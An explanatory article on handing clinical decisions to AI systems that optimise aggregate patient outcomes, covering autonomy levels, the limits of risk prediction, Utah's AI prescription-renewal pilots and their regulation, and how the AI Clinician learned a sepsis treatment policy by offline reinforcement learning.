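# Delegating medical decisions to AI systems that optimise aggregate patient outcomes

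## What does it mean to hand a medical decision to an AI system?

Delegating a medical decision to an AI system means letting software make a defined class of clinical choices, within stated limits, that take effect without a clinician first approving each one. The choices range from renewing a repeat prescription to deciding who should have an operation. Many proposed systems pick the action with the best expected aggregate outcome, a single number that sums or averages results, such as deaths avoided or years of life gained, over many patients. Psychologists were already arguing in the 1950s, before modern AI, about whether formulas predict better than clinicians, and doctors have used risk scores for decades. Newer systems can also select the treatment, and some can start it.

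Suppose a man of 80 feels well, but a scan shows an abdominal aortic aneurysm 58 mm wide. This is a bulge in the body's main artery that usually causes no symptoms until it bursts, and a burst aneurysm kills about 80% of patients. A surgeon can replace the weak section in an open operation, line it from inside with a graft passed up through an artery (endovascular repair), or monitor the aneurysm with regular scans. Guidelines recommend repair for men of any age once the aneurysm reaches 55 mm.

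Age matters a good deal, though. Biemond, Paping and colleagues (2026), in *Considerations with Respect to Elective Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Repair in Older People*, studied 48,557 planned repairs in the Netherlands. Since 2013, fewer than 4% of men under 70 died within 90 days of open repair, against up to 8% of men in their eighties. Endovascular repair was much safer, with under 2% of men below 80 dying within 90 days. Older men also had less to gain from repair, because they had fewer years left in which a rupture could have happened. Median survival after a successful repair was 10.1 years for men of 70 and 6.2 years for men of 80. The trials behind the 55 mm threshold enrolled younger patients.

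### From showing a risk to acting alone

Software can be used at several points in the care of the man with the aneurysm. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes American doctors use for billing, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software by what the output does. The AMA's coding panel accepted the current wording in May 2026. The table applies the appendix's categories to this man's care.

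| What the software does | AMA category | In this man's case | If no clinician responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a risk | Augmentative | Displays his chance of rupture over three years | Nothing happens |
| Recommends | Autonomous, Level I | Suggests monitoring, with a scan in six months | Nothing happens |
| Acts unless stopped | Autonomous, Level II | Alerts the surgeon that it will book the scan tomorrow | The booking goes through |
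| Acts alone | Autonomous, Level III | Books each scan and changes the interval as the aneurysm grows | Care continues as the software has set it |

The biggest change comes when software no longer needs a doctor's approval to act. If it proceeds unless someone objects, a surgeon too busy to read its alert has in effect approved the plan, whereas an unread recommendation would have left the patient's care unchanged. Even at Level III a doctor is still involved, but typically reviews results over many interventions.

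The AMA's use of "autonomous" for software that only recommends is confusing. It means that the software reaches its conclusion without a doctor's help, but delegation depends on who makes the decision. Software is decision support if a clinician decides, and an autonomous system if its output takes effect without a clinician approving that case first. By this test, Level I is decision support, and Levels II and III are autonomous.

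Bitterman and colleagues borrowed a different scale from self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists its five degrees: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The legal paper *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes partly automated systems, which make the decision but ask for human input in certain instances. A system that decides clear cases and hands the rest to a clinician (escalation) is autonomous for some patients and decision support for others, so a single label for the product can mislead.

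### Prediction, treatment effect and choice

Predicting what will happen to the man, estimating what surgery would change, and deciding whether he should have it are separate tasks. Software can do one of them well and still be little help with the next.

A prediction gives the chance of an outcome under the care that similar patients usually get. Leone, Broda and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death*, cite one large database in which 2.2% of aneurysms of 55 to 60 mm ruptured within three years, 6.0% of those of 61 to 70 mm, and 18.4% of larger ones. Yet their own pooled estimate for all aneurysms above 55 mm is 25.7% over an average of 2.2 years. Much of the gap probably comes from who was in the studies, since patients too ill for surgery dominate the literature on large aneurysms left unrepaired. A model trained on those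 patients would overstate the risk for a fit man of 80, and its prediction would alarm him needlessly.

A treatment effect is the difference between what would happen with the treatment and what would happen without it, so a high risk of rupture doesn't by itself mean that a patient would be better off with surgery. Rough arithmetic with the figures above illustrates this. Of 100 men in their eighties with aneurysms of 55 to 60 mm, about 8 would die within 90 days of open repair. Under monitoring, about 2 would have a rupture within three years, and fewer than 2 would die of it. Over three years, then, open repair looks worse than waiting. Above 70 mm, the same calculation gives about 15 deaths from rupture and 8 from surgery, so repair looks better. With endovascular repair, the expected deaths are close to equal even for the smaller aneurysms, and the benefit of repair keeps growing after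 the third year. These numbers come from different populations, and the surgical deaths occurred among people whom surgeons had judged fit enough to operate on, so the calculation can't settle any real case.

Using a prediction of who will do badly to decide who gets treated can kill people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it reserves radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they don't get radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to it. They die sooner than they would have with treatment, and the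 model now looks more accurate than before because it had predicted that they would do badly.

The same paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In its simulations, the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), could improve by more than 0.1 while patients fared worse. The paper also shows that if a model's predicted percentages match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it, then its use has changed nobody's outcome and it was no help in deciding.

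*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) explains that a standard risk model gives the chance of an outcome on the assumption that doctors keep treating patients as they always have. This is a problem because the model is meant to change how doctors treat them. The alternative is to predict the outcome separately under each available treatment, which requires randomised trials or records of every factor that influenced both the treatment and the result. A larger dataset or a better algorithm doesn't remove this requirement.

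Choosing is a further step, and the only one that requires a judgement about what matters. Suppose the estimates for the man of 80 are exactly right. He might refuse any operation that could kill him before his granddaughter's wedding in the spring. His neighbour, with the same scan and the same estimates, might find life with an unrepaired aneurysm unbearable and accept the risk. Neither has misread the evidence. Better data can correct a wrong prediction or effect estimate, but it can't determine how much a death next month should weigh against a death in four years. A system that chooses must therefore use some weighting, even if nobody wrote it down.

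### What it means to optimise an aggregate outcome

A policy is a rule that maps a patient's condition to a treatment. Write *x* for what the system knows about a patient, π(*x*) for the treatment that the policy assigns, and *B* for the benefit that the patient then gets, expressed as one number. For *n* patients the average benefit of the policy is

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i\big(\pi(x_i)\big)$$

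and optimising the aggregate outcome means using the policy with the highest *V*. The number *B* could be survival at three years, years of life, or years of life weighted by their quality (QALYs). Nobody can observe *B* for a treatment that a patient didn't receive, so in practice a system maximises an estimate of *V*.

Maximising the average outcome is less cold than it sounds. If treatment is plentiful and the policy may treat each kind of patient differently, it achieves the highest average by giving each kind the treatment expected to benefit them most. A conscientious doctor who follows trial evidence does much the same. The 55 mm threshold is itself based on averages, since early open repair of smaller aneurysms did not improve survival in the British and American trials described in *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability* (2026).

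The choice that gives the best aggregate outcome can be wrong for an individual patient for more specific reasons. One is that *x* omits relevant facts about the patient. Imagine 100 men whose records look identical, of whom 80 would gain a year of life from surgery and 20 would lose a year and a half. The average gain is half a year, so the system's best policy is to operate on all of them. A surgeon who watches one of the 20 struggle across the consulting room has information that is missing from *x*. *Personalized Prevention of Osteoradionecrosis of the Jaws* (2026), a review of a complication of radiotherapy, makes the general point that a treatment can help some patients and harm others while its average effect stays close to zero.

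The formula also applies one definition of benefit to everyone, including the man with the wedding to attend. When operating slots are scarce, maximising average benefit may require giving his slot to someone who would gain more from it, which a doctor acting only for him would resist.

### How different systems reach a choice

The oldest kind of system is the rule-based program. People weigh the harms and benefits in advance and write the rules by hand, such as one that refers a man for repair if his aneurysm measures 55 mm or more. The AMA's *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices* gives a more complex example, an algorithm that ranks the drug options for a particular cancer patient.

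Risk models learn from records to estimate the probability of an outcome from a patient's characteristics. The prediction becomes a treatment policy only when somebody adds a threshold, such as "treat if the risk exceeds 10%". Choosing that threshold is a value judgement, often made with little explanation. In small cell lung cancer, for instance, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect treatment to be futile.

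Learned treatment policies do not use a separate threshold. Most come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods that search for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in medicine. The state is the patient's condition (vital signs, laboratory tests, age), the action is a treatment such as a dose of fluids in sepsis, and the reward scores the result, perhaps with small rewards for improving measurements and a large one for survival. The value judgement is in the reward, which somebody has to write as a number.

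Developers train language models to continue text and then adjust them with further feedback. Given a patient's notes and a question, a model produces a recommendation piece by piece, continuing the text in the way its training made likely. Unless developers add one, it has no explicit measure of patient benefit, so its priorities come from its training texts and feedback. This lets it handle a free-text history that no rule covers, but also makes it hard to establish what, if anything, it is optimising in a clinical case.

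### The case for delegation, and the worries about it

Defenders of delegation often begin with unwarranted variation, meaning differences in care that patients' conditions and wishes don't explain. Two men with the same aneurysm and the same preferences may get different advice from different surgeons. Practice also varies between countries. In 2013 and 2014, English surgeons repaired aneurysms that were on average about 5 mm wider than those American surgeons repaired. A fixed policy treats similar cases the same way, but it also repeats any mistake in all of them, so consistency is only worth having if the policy is good.

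A second argument, about accuracy, goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed twenty studies that compared skilled judges with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently did better, as *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* recounts, and many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility. Grove and colleagues later compared the two approaches across 136 psychological and medical studies.

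Later research found that algorithms have a real but modest advantage over human judgement. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports a pooled figure of *d* = 0.12, or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance. Doctors are markedly weak at some tasks. Their intuitive survival estimates for patients in palliative cancer care, for example, are mostly inaccurate and too optimistic, according to *Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology*.

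Meehl's admirers sometimes claim more than his result supports. He compared predictions, and he gave the formulas the same cues as the human judges. The studies did not test who better estimates the effect of a treatment, let alone who better chooses one, and a doctor at the bedside often has cues that the record lacks. Several of his successors conclude only that people should pick the variables and models should combine them. That is a good argument for letting software do the forecasting, but handing over the decision needs further evidence.

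The most practical argument for delegation is a shortage of staff. Dan Liljenquist, chief strategy officer of the hospital group Intermountain Health, expects up to 40% of the people who provide care today to have retired by 2035, and he doesn't expect training to replace them fast enough. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* reported his estimate in a story on the state's AI pilots, which include automated prescription renewals. This is only one executive's expectation, given at a launch event. But if the alternative to software is a long wait or no appointment at all, a system could be worse than a good doctor and still leave patients better off.

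The worries are at least as varied. Perera and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about learned policies, concede that a system trained on past care can inherit its biases. The system may maximise a reward that only loosely tracks what patients need. Many learned policies are too opaque for a doctor to check how they reach their recommendations. Average outcomes can improve while one group of patients does worse. Doctors who supervise a system that is usually right may stop noticing when it is wrong. Patients may never learn that software made the choice, or get a chance to say what they would have preferred. When a delegated decision injures someone, the doctor, the hospital and the developer may each have a plausible reason to blame the others.

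## What are AI systems allowed to decide now?

Regulators have so far let software make only a few narrow medical decisions without a clinician approving each case, and none is comparable to deciding whether a man of 80 should have his aneurysm repaired. The most established are testing for diabetic eye disease and adjusting insulin doses. Several companies in the American state of Utah want software to decide prescriptions too, although a doctor there still appears to approve every one before it reaches a pharmacy.

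### The eye test and the insulin pump

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye tests. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, the first AI system it allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the software finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it advises another test in 12 months. The software doesn't choose a treatment, but a case it misses can go untreated for a year.

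Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, led the trial behind the authorisation. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images. Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could analyse, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It missed about one case in eight. The trial didn't follow patients to find out whether they kept more of their sight.

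The FDA has since authorised rival tests, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In a later trial of the original system in 164 children and young adults, everyone offered the test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, against 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way. The increase came more from convenience than from better diagnosis. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, including retinal tests, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

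Automated insulin pumps go further, because they treat the patient. The FDA approved the first one in 2016. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm predicts where the level is heading, and the pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. The pump can make nearly 300 adjustments a day, too many for a clinician to approve each one. The doctor and patient set limits in advance, and with most systems the patient still enters meals.

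Sue Brown and colleagues tested one such system for six months in 168 people with type 1 diabetes and published the results in 2019. Patients using the automated pump had glucose in the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. Time in range is a proxy for the complications patients fear, such as blindness and kidney failure, but it is closely related to both. A wrong dose also shows up on the sensor within hours and the next dose can correct it, an advantage that few medical decisions share. A surgeon who recommends repairing an aneurysm may not find out for years, if ever, whether the advice was good.

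### How Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test products. The Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026) requires the office to get the agreement of the agencies concerned. For prescribing, that means the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors.

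Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video appointments with doctors, was the first company to get such an agreement for prescriptions. Both sides signed in October 2025, although the text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The service opened in January 2026. The state promises not to enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct when the software authorises a renewal, but patients keep their right to sue.

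Suppose a woman has run out of her blood pressure tablets. She learns that she is dealing with an AI system, proves her identity online and photographs the bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database in case another doctor has since changed her dose. It then asks whether the drug is working and about any side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or the records conflict, it sends her case to a Doctronic doctor. She or her pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. The software can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

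The agreement lists about 190 drugs, including amlodipine for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, sertraline for depression, the blood thinner apixaban and many contraceptives. Donepezil, for Alzheimer's disease, is a surprising inclusion because the software depends heavily on the patient's own account, which dementia makes less reliable. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defends the list partly by saying that it leaves out injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, for which the memo mentions kidney tests as relevant, and statins, for which it mentions liver tests.

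Doctronic's independence is meant to grow in three phases:

- In phase one, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- In phase two, the software sends renewals directly, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors review a sample of 5–10% each month.

Doctronic's software is therefore decision support until phase two, when it would become an autonomous system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase.

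Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move on. This is an improvement, because a long run of uneventful contraceptive renewals is weak evidence that the software can safely renew blood thinners. A remaining weakness is that the agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software but doesn't set a minimum rate.

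### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The software proposed renewal for about 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

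This kind of caution makes some patients wait longer, but it is the safer mistake. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the office said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. These positions will eventually conflict, because a system that escalates fewer cases saves doctors more time but also approves more cases that it shouldn't.

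A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first doctor didn't approve, and at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. This higher figure deserves some suspicion because no one describes a second doctor rechecking the approvals, so the extra step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Still, the second doctor usually disagreed with the first, which suggests that some of the original 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that state officials prepared for the Medical Licensing Board, similarly claims that reviewers agree with the software about as often as with each other.

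Fierce Healthcare calls the patient sample small but gives no number. If there had been 250 requests, the software would have proposed about 180 renewals, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 95%. Even if none of those 180 renewals led to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as one in 60. After 1,250 renewals without serious harm, it could still be as high as about one in 400. Rare harms are the main worry with drugs that doctors already consider safe enough to renew routinely, and a pilot of this size is too small to find them.

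The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation. More importantly, they judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If it never asked the woman with high blood pressure about her fainting spells, the reviewer would see no mention of them and agree. High agreement shows that the software reaches the conclusions doctors would from the same notes, but those notes may be incomplete.

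About three months after launch, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office's page on the pilot's progress, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its software and the supervising doctors disagreed, and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

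### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the service was live, but their main argument was medical. A refill, they wrote, is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and patients who renew without a proper assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians has also objected to software approving any renewal that a doctor doesn't review at the time.

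The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. They also said several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. This is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's worry about later phases, when a doctor's approval comes after the prescription or, for most patients, not at all.

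The office gave a better reply in its memo of 6 May, which compared the software with how doctors actually renew prescriptions. In busy clinics, a covering doctor often works through a queue of requests with only a brief look at each patient. Utah pharmacists can already supply up to 30 days of many drugs in an emergency without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so for some of them the alternative to software may be running out of tablets. On this evidence, patients often don't receive the careful reassessment that the board describes.

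The memo also explains why the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may remember the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Doctronic's software has only a pharmacy record and a text conversation, and it treats long-term illness, where missing records matter most. For example, a drug that was safe for a patient a year ago may be dangerous now if her kidney function has declined.

The office recommended a compromise under which Doctronic must encourage patients to share their full medical records or accept a free video appointment, but may still serve those who decline. It also proposed extra safeguards for riskier drugs. For instance, the software should ask about bleeding before each renewal of apixaban, and the patient should see a doctor at around 90 days. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache tablets, have since come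 off the list. The board lost the argument over suspension but won several smaller ones, and it now has a working group that reviews proposals with the office.

### Psychiatric drugs, long-term illness and acne

Utah's later agreements are narrower or have clearer tests. Legion Health renews maintenance drugs for psychiatric conditions, such as SSRIs for depression, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Its software must escalate if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with more than 98% of the software's decisions, according to a comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail either test, although the companies may not count disagreements in the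 same way.

August AI, which the state announced in October 2026, will renew prescriptions for adults with stable long-term conditions. FOX 13 News reported that its first list has about 148 medicines and starts with the lower-risk ones. The software checks for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and signs of suicidal thinking. The same day, the state announced another company, Expect Fitness, which uses AI to draft pelvic-floor exercise plans. Physical therapists review the plans in the first phase.

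Nolla Health's pilot is the most ambitious, because its software may write a first prescription. An adult with acne photographs their face from five angles and answers questions about their health. The software scores how severe the acne is and picks from eight creams and gels, including tretinoin and clindamycin. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. It also may not treat people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or people with severe acne.

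The service opened on 5 October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the planned stages. Doctors check every prescription in advance until the pilot has treated 100 patients. The software then prescribes by itself for another 400, with a doctor reviewing its work weekly. After that, doctors check at least 10% each month. To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the reviewing doctors and must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient whom the rules exclude from the drug. Holland & Knight add that two doctors review each prescription in the first stage. After a severe adverse event, doctors would go back to reviewing every case in advance.

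Acne cream is a sensible place to start because its likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually end when they stop using the cream. The hard-stop test is stricter than anything in Doctronic's original agreement, but its value depends on how many patients the software should refuse. If only three of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have severe acne, a perfect score shows only that the software recognised those three. Nolla could make the test much more informative by adding simulated patients who should be refused.

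| Company | What the software may decide | What it needs before it can send prescriptions without prior review | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 drugs | 250 filled prescriptions in each drug group and state approval | Doctors approve each renewal first |
| Legion Health | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | No reported move beyond prior review |
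| August AI | Renewals of about 148 drugs | Written approval from regulators | Begins with prior review |
| Nolla Health | First and repeat prescriptions of eight acne treatments | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Open since 5 October, with prior review |

Headlines about AI prescribing without a doctor are therefore premature. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still describes a doctor approving each of Doctronic's proposals and checking each of Nolla's prescriptions. No published account shows that any of the four companies had issued a prescription without prior review by early November 2026. Nolla could be the first to do so, since it needs only 100 patients to reach its second stage. Doctronic's first term ended in October, and extending it requires a new decision by the office.

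### Rules elsewhere

Utah can suspend only its own rules. Federal law determines whether a program counts as a medical device, depending largely on whether it advises a professional or replaces one. A 2016 law exempts software from FDA regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, it must give its recommendations to a health professional, and that professional must be able to check the reasoning without relying mainly on the software.

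The FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption in guidance issued in January 2026. It had previously treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce device rules for that reason alone if only one option is clinically appropriate. The change helps makers of decision support software, but not makers of autonomous systems. LumineticsCore doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images. A renewal system in Doctronic's second phase apparently wouldn't qualify either, because no professional would see the recommendation before it took effect. Utah's office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority and that it coordinates with federal agencies, but this doesn't settle whether device rules apply to such a system.

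The FDA is running its own waiver experiment, the TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025. Selected companies may offer digital devices for long-term conditions before the devices have the usual authorisation, provided that the companies collect data on how patients do. TEMPO works alongside a Medicare scheme called ACCESS, which ties part of a provider's payment to measured results such as lower blood pressure. Blood pressure is a proxy for what patients care about, but a much closer one than a doctor's agreement.

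A more capable system may come from ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research. Its ADVOCATE programme is paying for AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease around the clock, and for a second AI system to supervise them. The aim is FDA authorisation. Letting AI adjust a heart failure patient's drugs would delegate far more than letting it renew them, because the right dose can change within days and a wrong one can put the patient in hospital.

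The European Union regulates most clinical software as medical devices, with higher classes for software whose errors could do more harm. An independent body must usually assess software that informs treatment before it can be sold. Closed-loop systems that both measure and treat, such as automated insulin pumps, fall into the highest class. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including using good data, keeping records and designing the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An amending law has delayed these duties until August 2028 for AI in medical devices, which until then will be regulated mainly by the device rules.

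Britain also treats clinical AI mainly as a medical device. A national commission on how to regulate it made 44 recommendations, which were officially accepted in October 2026. A company that wants its software to make decisions in Britain must still satisfy the existing device rules, because accepting the recommendations doesn't itself authorise any product.

### Licensing software like a clinician

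Some people would prefer to license AI systems roughly as states license doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that software which increasingly works like a clinician should meet common standards before it practises. In slides for the Medical Licensing Board, Utah officials outline one version of this idea. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division could take action against it afterwards. The slides also present three other possibilities: keeping software under a collaborating doctor, requiring evidence from structured trials, and monitoring each product throughout its life.

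Abu Dhabi's AI Clinician Framework, also from October 2026, takes a similar approach, attaching permission to particular clinical activities. This is appealing because permission can be narrow. A hospital can authorise a surgeon to repair aneurysms and later withdraw that permission without ending her career. An AI system might likewise qualify to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets but not to change them.

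A doctor changes little in the days after she passes her examinations, but a company can replace its software in that time. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after its approval with much less scrutiny than it first received. A licence for software would therefore have to cover a specific version, or require a new test after each substantial change.

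### Evidence of benefit, or agreement with doctors

None of these routes consistently requires a company to prove that patients live longer or better. Device regulators come closest. The FDA had results comparing the eye test's accuracy with a demanding reference standard, and trials of automated pumps measured patients' glucose. European rules require evidence of clinical benefit, but an accurate diagnosis counts as one form of it. An eye test can therefore reach the market without evidence that it helps patients keep their sight.

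Utah's waivers mainly require AI systems to agree with doctors. This is a reasonable first safety check because it is quick and catches gross errors before they reach a patient. But it is a poor measure of benefit, because a system can't show that it is better than doctors if every disagreement with them counts against it. Suppose that doctors routinely renew omeprazole, a heartburn drug on Doctronic's list, for people who could stop taking it. Software that suggests stopping would score worse than software that copies the doctors.

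Doctronic's later benchmarks, which add patient satisfaction and how long renewals take in phase three, don't solve this. The company must report any adverse outcomes it learns of, and an annual review is supposed to cover clinical results, but neither would show what would have happened without the software. To find out, the state could offer the service to a random half of a large group of patients, then compare the two halves' missed doses, blood pressure control and hospital visits. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, says that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. If he is even partly right, a trial of a few thousand people should find fewer missed doses among those offered the service, though it would probably be too small to detect a drop in deaths.

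Licensing wouldn't automatically require more evidence about patient outcomes. Doctors qualify through examinations and supervised practice, without having to prove that their patients live longer than other doctors' patients. Society accepts this partly because each doctor treats a limited number of people and works among colleagues who may notice mistakes. A single program could renew prescriptions for a whole state and make the same mistake for every patient, so there is a good case for holding it to a higher standard.

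The prescribing systems in Utah also only apply guidelines, either to a drug that a doctor has already chosen or, in Nolla's case, to a short list of mild drugs. They don't look for the treatment with the best expected outcome. Measuring their agreement with doctors is a fairly natural way to test them, but it would be a bad way to test a system meant to find better treatments than doctors do. Regulators have not yet decided what they would require of such a system. Margaret Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, told reporters in October that the state didn't yet know which decisions AI should never make. Her officials had already asked the Medical Licensing Board to help them assess about 40 more proposals.

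## How does a system learn which treatments give the best outcomes?

Software trained to agree with doctors can at best match them. To find better treatments, a system has to learn from how patients fared after treatment. A chess program can learn by trial and error, losing thousands of games, but nobody would let software learn that way on patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses records of past treatment to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing treatments. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that researchers at Imperial College London and their American colleagues published in 2018.

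### How the AI Clinician learned

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Intensive care doctors treat it with fluids, given through a drip to keep blood flowing to the organs, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too much fluid can also damage organs, and practice varies greatly. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They wrote that after decades of research doctors still don't know, among other things, how much fluid an individual patient needs, when to start vasopressors or how to balance the two.

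The developers took records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and set a fifth of them aside for checking. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into steps of four hours, then described treatment in terms that an algorithm could work with:

- The state, *s*, is the patient's condition during one step. The developers recorded 48 facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and a clustering algorithm sorted similar patients into 750 groups. Each group is a state.
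- The action, *a*, is a dose of each treatment. There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, from none to the top quarter of the doses that doctors gave, which makes a grid of 25 combinations.
- The transition probability, *T*(*s*′, *s*, *a*), is the chance that a patient in state *s* who gets treatment *a* will be in state *s*′ four hours later. The developers estimated it by counting.
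- The reward, *r*, is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if the patient had died, and zero at every step before that.
- The discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts. The developers chose 0.99, so a reward 18 steps (three days) ahead counts for 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%, of an immediate one.

The algorithm's task is to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward to expect after giving treatment *a* in state *s*. To score the care that doctors had given, it went through the records step by step and adjusted its estimate each time:

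$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *s*′ and *a*′ are the patient's next state and next treatment, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one step in one patient's record can move the estimate. Suppose that a moderate dose of fluid in some state currently scores 40. A patient who got it moves to a state where her next treatment scores 60. No reward has arrived yet, so the target for the estimate is 0.99 × 60, or 59.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 40 to 59.4 and becomes 41.9. After many such updates, the deaths and survivals at the end of the records affect the scores of earlier decisions.

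The developers found the system's own policy by a related method. They started from a random policy, used the transition probabilities to calculate how well patients would do under it, switched every state to its best-scoring treatment, and repeated this until nothing changed. The final policy gives each state the treatment with the highest score:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

All of this assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the patient's past. A woman whose blood pressure has been falling for hours and another whose pressure is recovering may be assigned the same state, and the policy would then recommend the same treatment for both.

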